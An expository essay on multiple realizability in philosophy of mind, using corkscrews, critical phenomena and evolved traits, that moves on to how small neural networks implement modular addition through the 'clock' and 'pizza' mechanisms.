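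These examples raise a problem for Kim's identity claim that McClamrock does not spell out. Suppose Nh plays the pain role only when it occurs in a working human nervous system. Then a piece of tissue in a laboratory dish could be in Nh without anyone being in pain, so being in pain would not be the same as being in Nh or Nr or Nm.

Kim could repair the identity by describing the realizers more fully. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguished a core realizer, such as the state Nh by itself, from a total realizer, which also includes the other states whose relations to Nh let it play its role. A list of total realizers would fit pain exactly. But every item on the new list contains the pattern of causes and effects that makes something a pain, so the items are no longer as dissimilar as jadeite and nephrite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louise Antony and Joseph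 Levine proposed counting realizers in this broad way in 1997, but mental states would then no longer be multiply realizable.

Philosophers also dispute whether a disjunction can be a property at all. David Armstrong objected in 1978 that a property should be the same thing in each of its instances. If one object is P and another is Q, both satisfy "P or Q", but they may have nothing in common. Lenny Clapp replied in 2001 with the example of colour. Anything coloured has some particular colour, so a complete list of the form "red or blue or yellow or ..." applies to exactly the things that are coloured. A red object and a blue one satisfy different parts of the list, but both are coloured, so they do have something in common.

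Clapp requires the disjuncts of a legitimate disjunctive property to share a common core of causal powers. Philosophers call the resulting account of realization the subset view, because the powers of the realized property are a subset of the powers of each realizer. *The Subset View of Realization* lists its attractions. A realizer is sufficient for the property because it has all of the property's powers and more, and several realizers can contain the same subset. Mental properties consist of causal powers on this view, so there is no special puzzle about how they can cause anything, and they can figure in causal laws.

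A made-up example shows why the size of the core matters. Let *a* and *b* be the powers that define pain, perhaps the powers to make a creature cry out and nurse its wound. The other letters stand for powers that the definition does not mention, such as *c*, the power to cause anxiety.

| Realizer added to the list | Its powers | Powers common to the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Nh (humans) | *a, b, c, d* | *a, b, c, d* |
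| Nr (reptiles) | *a, b, c, e* | *a, b, c* |
| Nm (Martians) | *a, b, e, f* | *a, b* |

For humans and reptiles, "Pain causes anxiety" is a further generalization that holds across two mechanisms. Once Martians are added, the three groups share only what the definition requires. Adding a realizer can shrink this shared core but never enlarge it. This is uncomfortable for Fodor, who stressed that the list is open-ended, because *a* and *b* are the only powers that every future realizer is certain to share. To expect future realizers to share *c* as well, we need some reason to think that whatever plays the pain role will also tend to cause anxiety.

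Kim could accept most of this. He objected only to disjunctions whose members are heterogeneous, and he found it hard to define "heterogeneous" without circularity. Clapp offers a noncircular definition, on which realizers are heterogeneous to the extent that they share no powers beyond the defining ones. Kim would still ask how a human pain can have only the powers in the core when, by his causal inheritance principle, it has every power of Nh. One can reply, along McClamrock's lines, that the event in the human's brain has all those powers, but we consider only some of them when we classify it as a pain.

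According to *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences* (2024), critics still say that if disjunctive realizers make a property irreducible, they also make it "scientifically wild or unprojectable". On Clapp's account, this may be true of only some functional properties, and we have to look at the realizers to tell which.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Two mechanisms must be alike in some respects to count as realizers of one function, and unlike in others to count as different realizers. Lawrence Shapiro turned this into a dilemma in *Multiple Realizations* (2000), and he and Thomas Polger pressed it again in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). If the mechanisms differ in ways that matter to how they perform the function, we should expect few laws to hold of both, apart from those that follow from the function's definition. If they do not, they are not different realizations.

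Shapiro's best-known example is the corkscrew. He denies that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design realize the function differently, because both metals help pull the cork in much the same way, by being rigid. Carl Gillett criticized this argument in 2003. One might say in his support that steel and aluminium have different atomic structures, so they may realize rigidity differently even if they do not realize cork-pulling differently. The number of realizations would then depend on which function we ask about, which seems right, but this gives us no new laws about corkscrews.

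A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew work by different mechanisms. The first has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, and the second has two arms that raise the screw with gears. Both remove corks, but anything called a corkscrew must do that. They break in different ways because only the winged one has gear teeth that can wear down, so studying its failures would teach us little about how the other fails.

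Both designs leave a hole in the cork, which the function of removing corks doesn't guarantee, but they do so because both contain a screw. A cork puller with two thin prongs, which slide down between the cork and the glass, leaves the cork whole. So the generalization about holes holds for tools with screws, not for cork removers in general, and in having a screw the two corkscrews share a mechanism. Shapiro can therefore say that wherever we find a generalization beyond what the function guarantees, we will also find that the realizers are alike.

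Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, reports that Shapiro wanted to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences of his own denial that multiple realization is widespread in nature. The same concern appears in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, which separates the autonomy of the special sciences from multiple realization. Even if psychological processes were abstract enough to occur in "copper, soul, or cheese", as Putnam put it, that would not explain why there are separate sciences of weather and rocks. On this view, a defender of the special sciences can give up multiple realization and look for a better reason to have separate special sciences.

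That answer does not settle the specific question about induction, since someone who studies a multiply realized kind still wants to know what to expect of the next member. The dilemma also allows for exceptions, because "few" laws does not mean none. Mechanisms can differ in most of the ways that matter to their function and still agree in a few others, as McClamrock's view of kinds would suggest. The interesting exceptions would be generalizations that hold across different mechanisms without depending on a part that the mechanisms share.

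Different kinds of cork puller seem to share a regularity that isn't part of their definition. A tight cork takes more force to remove than a loose one, whether the tool uses a screw, a pair of prongs, or a needle that pumps air into the bottle to push the cork out from below. These mechanisms have very little in common, but each has to overcome the friction between cork and glass, which is the same whichever tool is used.

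## What could make different mechanisms obey the same generalizations?

Friction explains why a tighter cork takes more force to remove, whichever tool we use. When nobody can name a shared explanation like friction, a regularity that holds across different mechanisms looks like a coincidence, which gives us no reason to expect it to hold for the next mechanism. Fodor admitted in 1997 that he could not explain such regularities, and in the passage that Loewer quotes, he guesses that this is what really bothers Kim. Other philosophers have proposed explanations, each of which would support only some generalizations about a functional kind.

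### Why teacups cannot think

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, after Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk. A real teacup lacks the structure to do either. There may be many ways to make a thinker, but all of them must respect these limits, so thinkers will resemble one another at least to that extent.

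Block guesses, for instance, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, because these are too shapeless to hold the necessary structure. He calls this a shot in the dark, and it would be of little use to a psychologist even if it were right. He offers it as a stand-in for limits that scientists may one day discover.

Eyes are a better example, because we know more about what they require. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Only some materials are transparent enough for that. Someone who had studied only vertebrate eyes could therefore predict that an octopus's eye has something transparent at the front. But she would be wrong to predict a blind spot. Vertebrates have one because their nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, while an octopus's fibres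 leave from the back. Optics allows both arrangements, so it gives no reason to expect ours in an octopus.

Selection, learning and design narrow the possibilities further. Pens work on different principles, but they don't dissolve in their own ink, because people wouldn't keep making pens that did. Children who learn fractions from different teachers end up understanding them in much the same way. Block thinks that these processes alone produce only superficial similarities: "There are no deep scientific laws of pens." Deeper similarities arise when a function is so demanding that the laws of nature leave only a few ways of performing it, and selection or design has to use one of them. He expects this to happen more with computers than with pens, and perhaps even more with minds.

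Block calls the properties that arise in this way D properties, for design and Disney. He contrasts them with realization properties, which come from the peculiarities of one mechanism. During the Second World War, for example, American military dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurized planes were reporting toothache. The pilots' sinuses expanded at altitude, which revived pains from earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Natural selection can hardly have favoured this effect, since our ancestors did not fly. If Martians feel pain through a different mechanism, we have little reason to expect the effect in them, so Kim's caution is right in this case.

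The psychologist Roger Shepard found a regularity of the opposite sort. If you try an unfamiliar fruit and like it, you will probably pick another that looks the same, and the more a fruit differs from the first, the less likely you are to pick it. In all the data that Shepard examined, which included pigeons perceiving colours and people perceiving Morse code, this probability fell exponentially with perceived difference, so if one step of difference halves it, three steps reduce it to an eighth. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's environment and needs, a good engineer would build this curve into it. Pigeon brains and human brains may carry out the task differently, but we know why both would follow the curve, and Block would expect the next evolved creature to follow it too.

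Psychologists cannot expect many results like this. Shepard emphasized that one can derive the curve by thinking about the problem, with little need for experiments. But most regularities that psychologists look for, such as pain causing anxiety, do not obviously follow from a description of the problem a creature has to solve.

The same class can thus be uniform for one property and mixed for another. A person who has lost a hand may feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the areas of the human brain that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. Perceiving creatures are a good basis for induction about Shepard's curve but a poor one for induction about this effect. When Fodor and Kim ask whether something like pain is a kind, Block thinks the answer is nearly always "Yes and no, to various degrees," because being a kind comes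 in degrees and is relative to the property we want to project.

Block supports this with a variation on Goodman's puzzle. An "emerire" is an emerald that someone has already observed or a sapphire that no one has. Emerires are a ridiculous class and "grue" is a ridiculous property, but it is reasonable to believe that all emerires are grue, since the observed ones are green emeralds and the unobserved ones are presumably blue sapphires. Following Donald Davidson, Block suggests that we should call whole hypotheses projectible, rather than classes or properties by themselves.

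He even thinks Kim overstated the case of jade. A million green pieces of jadeite give us some reason to expect nephrite to be green, because people call both minerals jade for their similar appearance, and the ways of producing that appearance must be limited. In the correlation model, r would be above zero, though perhaps only slightly.

Block does not claim to know how strong the limits on minds are, and he admits that without knowing this we can't tell how accurate Kim's picture of science is. The Disney Principle makes it likely that the realizers of pain have something in common besides realizing pain. But psychologists can't decide which results from humans to expect in Martians until someone finds out what that is.

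### Selected effects and side effects

The philosopher David Papineau told Richard Marshall in an interview that he, like Kim and Block, had always found it puzzling that different physical processes should give the same results. He has illustrated the puzzle with an imaginary case in which everyone who eats only reheated Brussels sprouts gets inflamed knees and ankles. In one person the sprouts carry a virus that attacks the joints, in another they cause gout, in a third they fail to supply something the cartilage needs, and so on for everybody else. We might accept two such causes of the same symptoms as a coincidence, but if there were dozens, we would insist that there was something more to explain.

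Water heaters contain many kinds of thermostat, which have little in common except that they all turn off the heat when the water is hot enough. This is not puzzling, because engineers chose each design for that effect. Papineau proposes that natural selection plays a similar part in biology. All territorial birds discourage intruders of their own species, but they may use songs, displays or odours to do it. Whatever variations first arose in a species, the ones that kept intruders away helped the birds that had them to breed. Papineau thinks learning works similarly within a lifetime, because an animal keeps the habits that bring it rewards, whatever changes in its brain produced them.

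If we call a device a thermostat only when it turns off the heat, then thermostats turn off the heat by definition, and there is nothing to explain. But if we identify the device as the part that responds when the water reaches a certain temperature, it is a further fact that this part turns off the heat. Functionalists define pain by its causes as well as its effects, so they face a similar question. If injury produces quite different states in octopuses, frogs and humans, why do all of those states make the animal pull away? Papineau answers that natural selection favoured them for doing so. Fodor could not avoid the question by allowing exceptions to his laws, since even a tendency to pull away would need explaining.

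Papineau expects a generalization to have a uniform underlying cause where there is no selection. He applies this to Fodor's example, Gresham's law. People accept money for goods because they expect others to accept it from them. If they trust one kind of money less than another, they spend that kind and keep the other. This holds for wampum, coins or cheques, so the law has a single explanation in the psychology of the people who use the money. Fodor was right that monetary exchanges have no interesting physical property in common, but they share a cause that explains the law. That cause would not help predict how quickly a given form of money wears out.

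Selection explains only the effects that it selects for. Someone who has taken a few water heaters apart can expect the next one to stop heating before the water gets too hot, but she can't expect its thermostat to contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, or to burn out in a thunderstorm. Rosenberg argues that selection makes further laws less likely. Natural selection picks out variants by only some of their effects, so it lets them differ in other ways. He expects these differences to be large enough, in the long run, to obstruct the empirical laws that Shapiro thought a science requires.

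The way a mechanism fails is often one of these unselected effects, but not always. If regulations require water heaters to go cold when the thermostat breaks, engineers will select for that too, and we can expect the next heater to do the same. So we need to know which effects were selected for, which is harder with animals than with appliances. Block considers the suggestion that pain distracts us because distraction made our ancestors attend to their injuries. But somebody running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to forget the ankle. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had warned that such stories are easy to invent, and that a trait may be a mere by-product of others. The Disney Principle has an advantage here, because physical limits can force every mechanism to have a by-product as easily as a useful effect.

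In the interview, Papineau adds another explanation, copying, based on Ruth Millikan's idea of a historical kind. All copies of the Bible have the same first word, however much they differ physically, because they descend from a common source. Unlike selection, copying also preserves features that serve no purpose. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and anyone who finds the mistake in one copy from that printing can expect it in the next. But copying doesn't support inferences about anything outside the line of descent, so it gives us no reason to expect the mistake in another printer's Bible.

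### When the details make no difference

If you heat water in a strong closed vessel, some of it becomes vapour. As the temperature rises, the liquid gets less dense and the vapour denser, until the difference between them disappears at water's critical point, which is at 647 kelvin and a pressure of about 22.1 megapascals. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 304 kelvin and about 7.4 megapascals. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, asks how such different fluids can behave identically as they approach their critical points.

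Let Ψ be the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour, and let ε be the distance from the critical temperature, expressed as a fraction. Close to the critical point,

Ψ ∝ ε^β.

The exponent β is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. So when either fluid gets ten times closer to its critical temperature, the density difference shrinks by a factor of 10^0.35, or about 2.2. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim took measurements for eight fluids and divided each fluid's density and temperature by their values at its critical point. When he plotted the results, they all fell on one curve. Physicists call this kind of agreement universality, and it extends to magnets, which lose their magnetization as they warm to a critical temperature. The same formula holds with magnetization in place of the density difference, and the exponent is about 0.32 in a simple model of a three-dimensional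 magnet.

Near the critical point, a fluid contains droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside still larger droplets of vapour, at every size from the microscopic to that of the vessel. The forces between molecules act only over short distances, but the droplets make even distant molecules behave in a correlated way. To find out what matters at large sizes, physicists use a method of repeated averaging called the renormalization group. They begin with a formula for the energy of one fluid. They group neighbouring molecules into small blocks, replace each block with its average, and rescale the result so that it looks like the original problem with different numbers in the formula. They then repeat these steps. Each round shrinks the terms that represent the details of particular molecules, while a few other terms grow. Fluids that differ only in the shrinking terms end up with the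 same formula, and so with the same β.

In this way physicists can calculate which differences between systems are irrelevant to β. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. Replacing nickel with iron therefore makes no difference, but flattening a magnet into a thin film does, because a film is in effect two-dimensional. In the simple model, a film has an exponent of 1/8, so getting ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces its magnetization only by a factor of about 1.3. (Batterman's figures, which date from 1971, also put superfluid helium in the same class as ordinary fluids. Physicists now put it in a different class because of its symmetry, although the two exponents are close.)

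Someone who knows this explanation can predict β for a fluid that nobody has measured, but not the fluid's toxicity or its critical temperature, which depends on the forces between its particular molecules.

Shapiro could say that these fluids and magnets are not different realizations, since they share the dimension and the symmetry that matter to their critical behaviour. Batterman asks why systems that differ in their details behave alike. We could explain each rainbow separately, from the sizes and shapes of the raindrops in that shower, and still not know why all rainbows have the same spacing when showers vary. Whether or not we call the fluids heterogeneous, we need to answer Batterman's question before we can say which differences to ignore in the next case.

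*Making Sense of Top-Down Causation* (2021) extends the comparison to biology, using classes of functionally equivalent systems as further examples of multiple realization. But universality supports predictions about fluids because physicists can show that the molecular details are irrelevant. Nobody has shown anything similar for pain, so nobody can list the differences between human and octopus brains that are irrelevant to anxiety.

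### Properties that occur together

Biological kinds rarely have the precision of a universality class. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, allows a kind to be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, even if no single property is essential. They occur together because some of them promote the others, or because an underlying process maintains them all. Members of a biological species, a standard example, resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and live in similar conditions. A white blackbird is still a blackbird, and we can expect it to build the usual kind of nest.

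A cluster can also occur in distantly related animals. The European mole, the golden moles of Africa and the marsupial moles of Australia evolved to dig independently, and all of them have compact bodies, powerful front limbs and eyes that are tiny or useless. Life underground explains why these features go together. A zoologist who heard of another mammal that lived by tunnelling would therefore have reason to expect poor eyesight. She would have no reason to expect a pouch, which marsupial moles inherited from ancestors that lived above ground. She also couldn't be sure of powerful front limbs, because some mole-rats dig with their teeth. Boyd's account allows for such exceptions, but they make the zoologist's predictions only probable.

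Kim's worry can still apply even if everyone agrees that the cluster of properties exists. Suppose one process holds the cluster together in some members of the kind and a different process does so in others. We would then need to explain why both processes maintain the same properties. Without that explanation, we would have no reason to expect those properties in a member that depends on a third process.

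### Naming the common cause

These explanations suggest a test for anyone who wants to project a property from some members of a functional kind to the rest. She should be able to name a common cause that is also present in the unexamined members, and show that it fixes the property regardless of the mechanism. If she can, she has a reason to set r high in the correlation model.

In one of Block's examples, secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both put people to sleep. Suppose every sleeping pill we have tested causes cancer, but all of them contained secobarbital. If the secobarbital molecule is the cause, we have no reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer. But Block mentions that artificially induced sleep might itself be carcinogenic. In that case the cause would be present with any sleeping pill, and the inference to diazepam would be sound. The test results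 would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them alone whether to expect diazepam to cause cancer.

A common cause can make two mechanisms obey some of the same generalizations but not others, as secobarbital and diazepam also illustrate. Both drugs act on the same receptor in the brain, at different sites, and both strengthen the effect of a chemical that quiets nerve cells. This explains why both can stop seizures and why people who become tolerant to one tend to be tolerant to the other. But a large dose of secobarbital can activate the receptor without that chemical and stop a person's breathing, while an overdose of diazepam alone is rarely fatal. Antihistamines make people sleepy through a different receptor, so we should not expect them to stop seizures.

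The common cause also determines which cases we can generalize to. If natural selection explains why pain makes animals pull away, we can expect the same of Martians who evolved in similar conditions. We can't expect it of a creature that came together by accident yesterday, even if injury puts it into some internal state. The evidence supports a generalization about evolved creatures, but the functional kind may also include creatures that didn't evolve. Kim could accept the narrower generalization, because it relies on a shared history, not just on the word "pain".

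A kind can pass the test without being a causal kind, although Kim thought projectible kinds should be causal. Block points out that designers have combined certain features in pens, such as a cylindrical shape and a point at one end that lets out ink. We can therefore predict a good deal about the next pen, although being a pen does not cause it to have these features. For networks that add modulo 59, the possible common causes include the arithmetic, the training procedure and the networks' shared design. To find out which properties these causes fix, we need to know how the clock and the pizza work.

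## How do the clock and pizza mechanisms add numbers?

Both mechanisms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock then adds two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza takes the midpoint between two points, which requires only addition, and then finds its direction using absolute values. Researchers described the two this way in 2023. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that they are different mechanisms, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) contains a similar argument. The names are still in use, though, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses "clock" to describe the first network of this sort that researchers reverse-engineered.

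### Adding angles

That network was a small transformer that adds modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its mechanism in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues renamed it the clock.

An ordinary clock face shows how to add numbers using angles. Its twelve numbers are 30° apart, and we can write 0 in place of 12. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we add their angles, 240° and 180°. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. We don't need to divide by 12 to find the remainder, because a full turn brings us back to where we started.

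A network stores a point on the circle as two coordinates. The number a becomes

(cos(wa), sin(wa)),

where w is the angle between one number and the next. For a modulus p, w is 360° × k/p, and k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers wind round the circle. On the clock face k is 1. If k were 5, the numbers 0 and 1 would be 150° apart, and counting from 0 up to 12 would take us round five times.

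To add two angles that it has only as coordinates, a network can use two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. This is awkward for a neural network, because most of its steps are weighted sums. Attention makes it easier, because the share of information that each attention head takes from a position can itself depend on the inputs. The head multiplies the information by that share, so its output can contain a product of the two inputs. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, two of the four heads computed products this way, each at a single frequency. The other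 two mainly strengthened the embeddings.

The last step gives each candidate answer c its logit:

Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network can compute these scores without multiplying inputs again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c and can be part of the network's weights.

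A single circle gives the right answer in principle, but the margin can be tiny. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Only the right answer scores 1 at all of them, but a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52.

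Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network worked this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Removing the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly. They also trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting values. All four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

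Nanda and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the network learned this. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the others until about round 10,000 of training, when it suddenly started to get them right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. They found that the clock had been forming gradually since about round 1,400, alongside the memorized answers. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a training rule that pushes the weights towards zero, removed the memorized answers. The clock does the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, their networks never grokked.

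### Taking the midpoint

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained one network, Model A, in which every attention weight was a constant. Such a network has to add the two embeddings together before it does anything else with them. Their Model B was a standard transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. Both learned to add perfectly, but they seemed to do it differently, and Zhong and colleagues called Model A's method the pizza. (One sentence later in their paper calls Model A the clock and Model B the pizza. It is a slip, as all their measurements show.)

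In the 8 + 6 example, the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7, which is 210°. That is the average of the two angles, so doubling it gives their sum, 420°, which again points to 2.

Midpoints for the same answer can also lie on opposite sides of the centre. For 1 + 1 the midpoint is at 30°, and for 7 + 7 it is at 210°, although both sums are 2 modulo 12. Doubling the angle removes the difference, since 60° and 420° are the same direction. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which give the pizza mechanism its name.

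In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets gives the direction, which depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Its size gives the distance from the centre, and a negative sign reverses the direction. For 8 and 6, the factor is cos 30°, or 0.87.

The network still has to double an angle without multiplying. Zhong and colleagues point out that for any angle t,

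|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17. A network can easily compute absolute values because its hidden units apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs sum to |x|.

The midpoint of 8 and 6 has coordinates (−0.75, −0.43). Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. To get a second coordinate, we turn the axes by 45° and subtract again, which gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°. The exact answer is 60°, but the nearest number on the clock face is still 2.

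The resulting logit is approximately

Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's logit with one extra factor. The factor is the same for every candidate c, so on a single circle it changes how far ahead the highest-scoring candidate is, but not which candidate that is.

Trained networks double the angle more accurately than this two-term formula does. In one network that simply added the embeddings and had no attention at all, Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of 44 hidden units that served a single circle, and found that together they produced a close copy of cos 2t. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how so many units cooperate. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and passes on its response at the angle 2φ. If there were infinitely many units, spread evenly round the circle,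 their total would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over one full turn. A real network has a few hundred units, so it computes something like the sum of rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error was between 3 and 5 per cent. They trained 151 networks with constant attention, and in 100 of them every hidden unit had the same main frequency on its way in and on its way out, as this explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 units.

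### Numbers on opposite sides

The pizza mechanism has trouble with numbers that lie opposite each other on the clock face, such as 1 and 7, or 2 and 8. The first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so a network that keeps only the midpoint can't distinguish them. The clock mechanism can, because it adds the angles, which gives 30° + 210° = 240° for the first pair and 60° + 240° = 300° for the second.

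With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but on a circle of frequency 1, numbers 29 apart come close, and the extra factor falls to 0.027. The right answer still has the highest logit, but its lead is so small that slight inaccuracies elsewhere in the network can put a wrong answer first. Adding a second circle of frequency 2 helps, as this calculation of the factor shows.

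| Distance between the inputs | Factor at frequency 1 | Factor at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 0.698 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.530 |
| 29 | 0.027 | 0.999 |

Doubling the frequency puts numbers that are opposite on the first circle close together on the second, so the second circle is strong where the first is weakest. The second circle is weak when the numbers are about 15 apart, where the first is still fairly strong.

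Model A had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. By the same formula, the first is weakest for numbers 26 apart, the second for numbers 10 apart and the third for numbers 2 apart. So when one circle gives almost no signal for a pair, the other two usually give a clear one.

Each of these circles also had a partner with twice its frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. It works slightly differently from an ordinary pizza. If we double the frequency on the clock face, 1 and 7 both land at 60°, and so does their midpoint. Their sum, 8, is at 240° on the original circle, directly opposite. For 2 and 8, the midpoint is at 120° and the sum, 10, is at 300°, opposite again. So for opposite numbers, the network can find the answer by reversing the direction of the midpoint on the doubled circle. This method fails for equal numbers (it would make 1 + 1 equal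 8), but the main circle is strongest for those pairs.

By the end of training, the partners in Model A contributed little. Removing them lowered accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent, and on their own they got 16.7 per cent of the sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early to compensate for the weak spots and that weight decay later makes them mostly redundant. In a similar network after only 600 rounds of training, removing one partner circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent.

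Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the two inputs' four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Any network that begins by adding two circular embeddings will therefore lose information when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, however it processes the midpoint afterwards. This is why they define the pizza mechanism by the factor in its logits rather than by the exact steps after the midpoint.

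### Telling a pizza from a clock

Both networks give the right answer for every pair, so Zhong and colleagues had to compare them in other ways. One measure was gradient symmetricity, the internal symmetry on which Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. The pizza formula produces a high score because it depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has exactly the same effect. The clock formula multiplies the inputs together, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

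A perfect clock would score zero on average over all pairs of inputs, because its formula makes the two effects differ in direction by the angle between the two inputs. Model B's 33.36 per cent is far below what a pizza would score but well above zero, even allowing for sampling error in the 100 random cases used. So the measurement is good evidence that Model B isn't a pure pizza, and weaker evidence that it is a pure clock.

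Their other measure, distance irrelevance, detects the pizza's extra factor. They recorded the logit of the correct answer for each of the 3,481 pairs. They then grouped the pairs by the difference between the inputs and compared the average spread of the logits within a group with the overall spread. The measure is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to about 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher values as typical of clocks. When the two measures disagree, they rely on distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and on gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

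"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests the formulas directly. It reduces Model A to one circle at a time (circle isolation) and compares the model's logits with what each formula predicts.

| Frequency of the isolated circle | Variance explained by the pizza formula | Variance explained by the clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The clock and pizza formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock formula would account for about 80 per cent of the variance even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly. These results, including the clock's 75 per cent, are therefore about what we should expect from a network that uses the pizza mechanism.

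Circle isolation also shows how much the networks rely on having several circles. With one circle, Model A got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its errors were concentrated at the distances where the extra factor is small. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while Model B got 100 per cent. (Elsewhere Zhong and colleagues give 99.7 per cent for Model A's three main circles. In that test they may have removed only the partner circles and kept the small remainder of the embedding.)

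Yip and colleagues later fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a network with constant attention. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. Yet this network could not multiply its inputs in the attention layer, and it worked from midpoints. When they considered only the part of the calculation that takes absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

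They traced the discrepancy to weaker signals at twice the main frequency, which work much like the accompanying pizzas. These signals raise the correct logit when the inputs are nearly opposite and lower it when they are close together. The pizza's factor does the reverse, so the two largely cancel and the total hardly depends on the distance between the inputs. Someone who looked only at this network's final scores would take it for a clock, so agreement with a formula for the output is not enough to establish which steps produced it.

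### Adjusting the attention

Models A and B differ in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained a range of networks in between. They gave each network an attention rate, α, and replaced its attention weights with a mixture:

α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention).

When the attention rate α is 0, the network is like Model A, and when it is 1, the network is like Model B. The researchers chose α at random for each network, trained it, and kept the networks that got every test pair right. Among those with circular embeddings, most with a low attention rate were pizzas and most with a high rate were clocks. The change was fairly sharp, so the researchers compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

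Wider networks, meaning those with longer embeddings, needed a higher attention rate before clocks became more common than pizzas. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. The same change from pizza to clock appeared when they varied the setup, for example by using a smoother function than ReLU or by giving the two inputs separate embeddings.

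But full attention does not guarantee a clock. After several attempts with networks eight times the usual width, Zhong and colleagues obtained one with full attention that counted as a pizza on both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent. In another network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. They also suggest that a network near the boundary might use some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

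### Networks without a circle

These comparisons all involve networks whose embeddings form circles. Zhong and colleagues checked this with a score that reaches 1 when the four main components of the embedding are perfect waves. They called a network circular if it scored at least 0.995, and Models A and B both scored about 0.998.

Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task were circular. The shares for networks with two, three and four layers were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. In some of the non-circular networks, the numbers lay along a line, and in others they lay along a looping three-dimensional curve.

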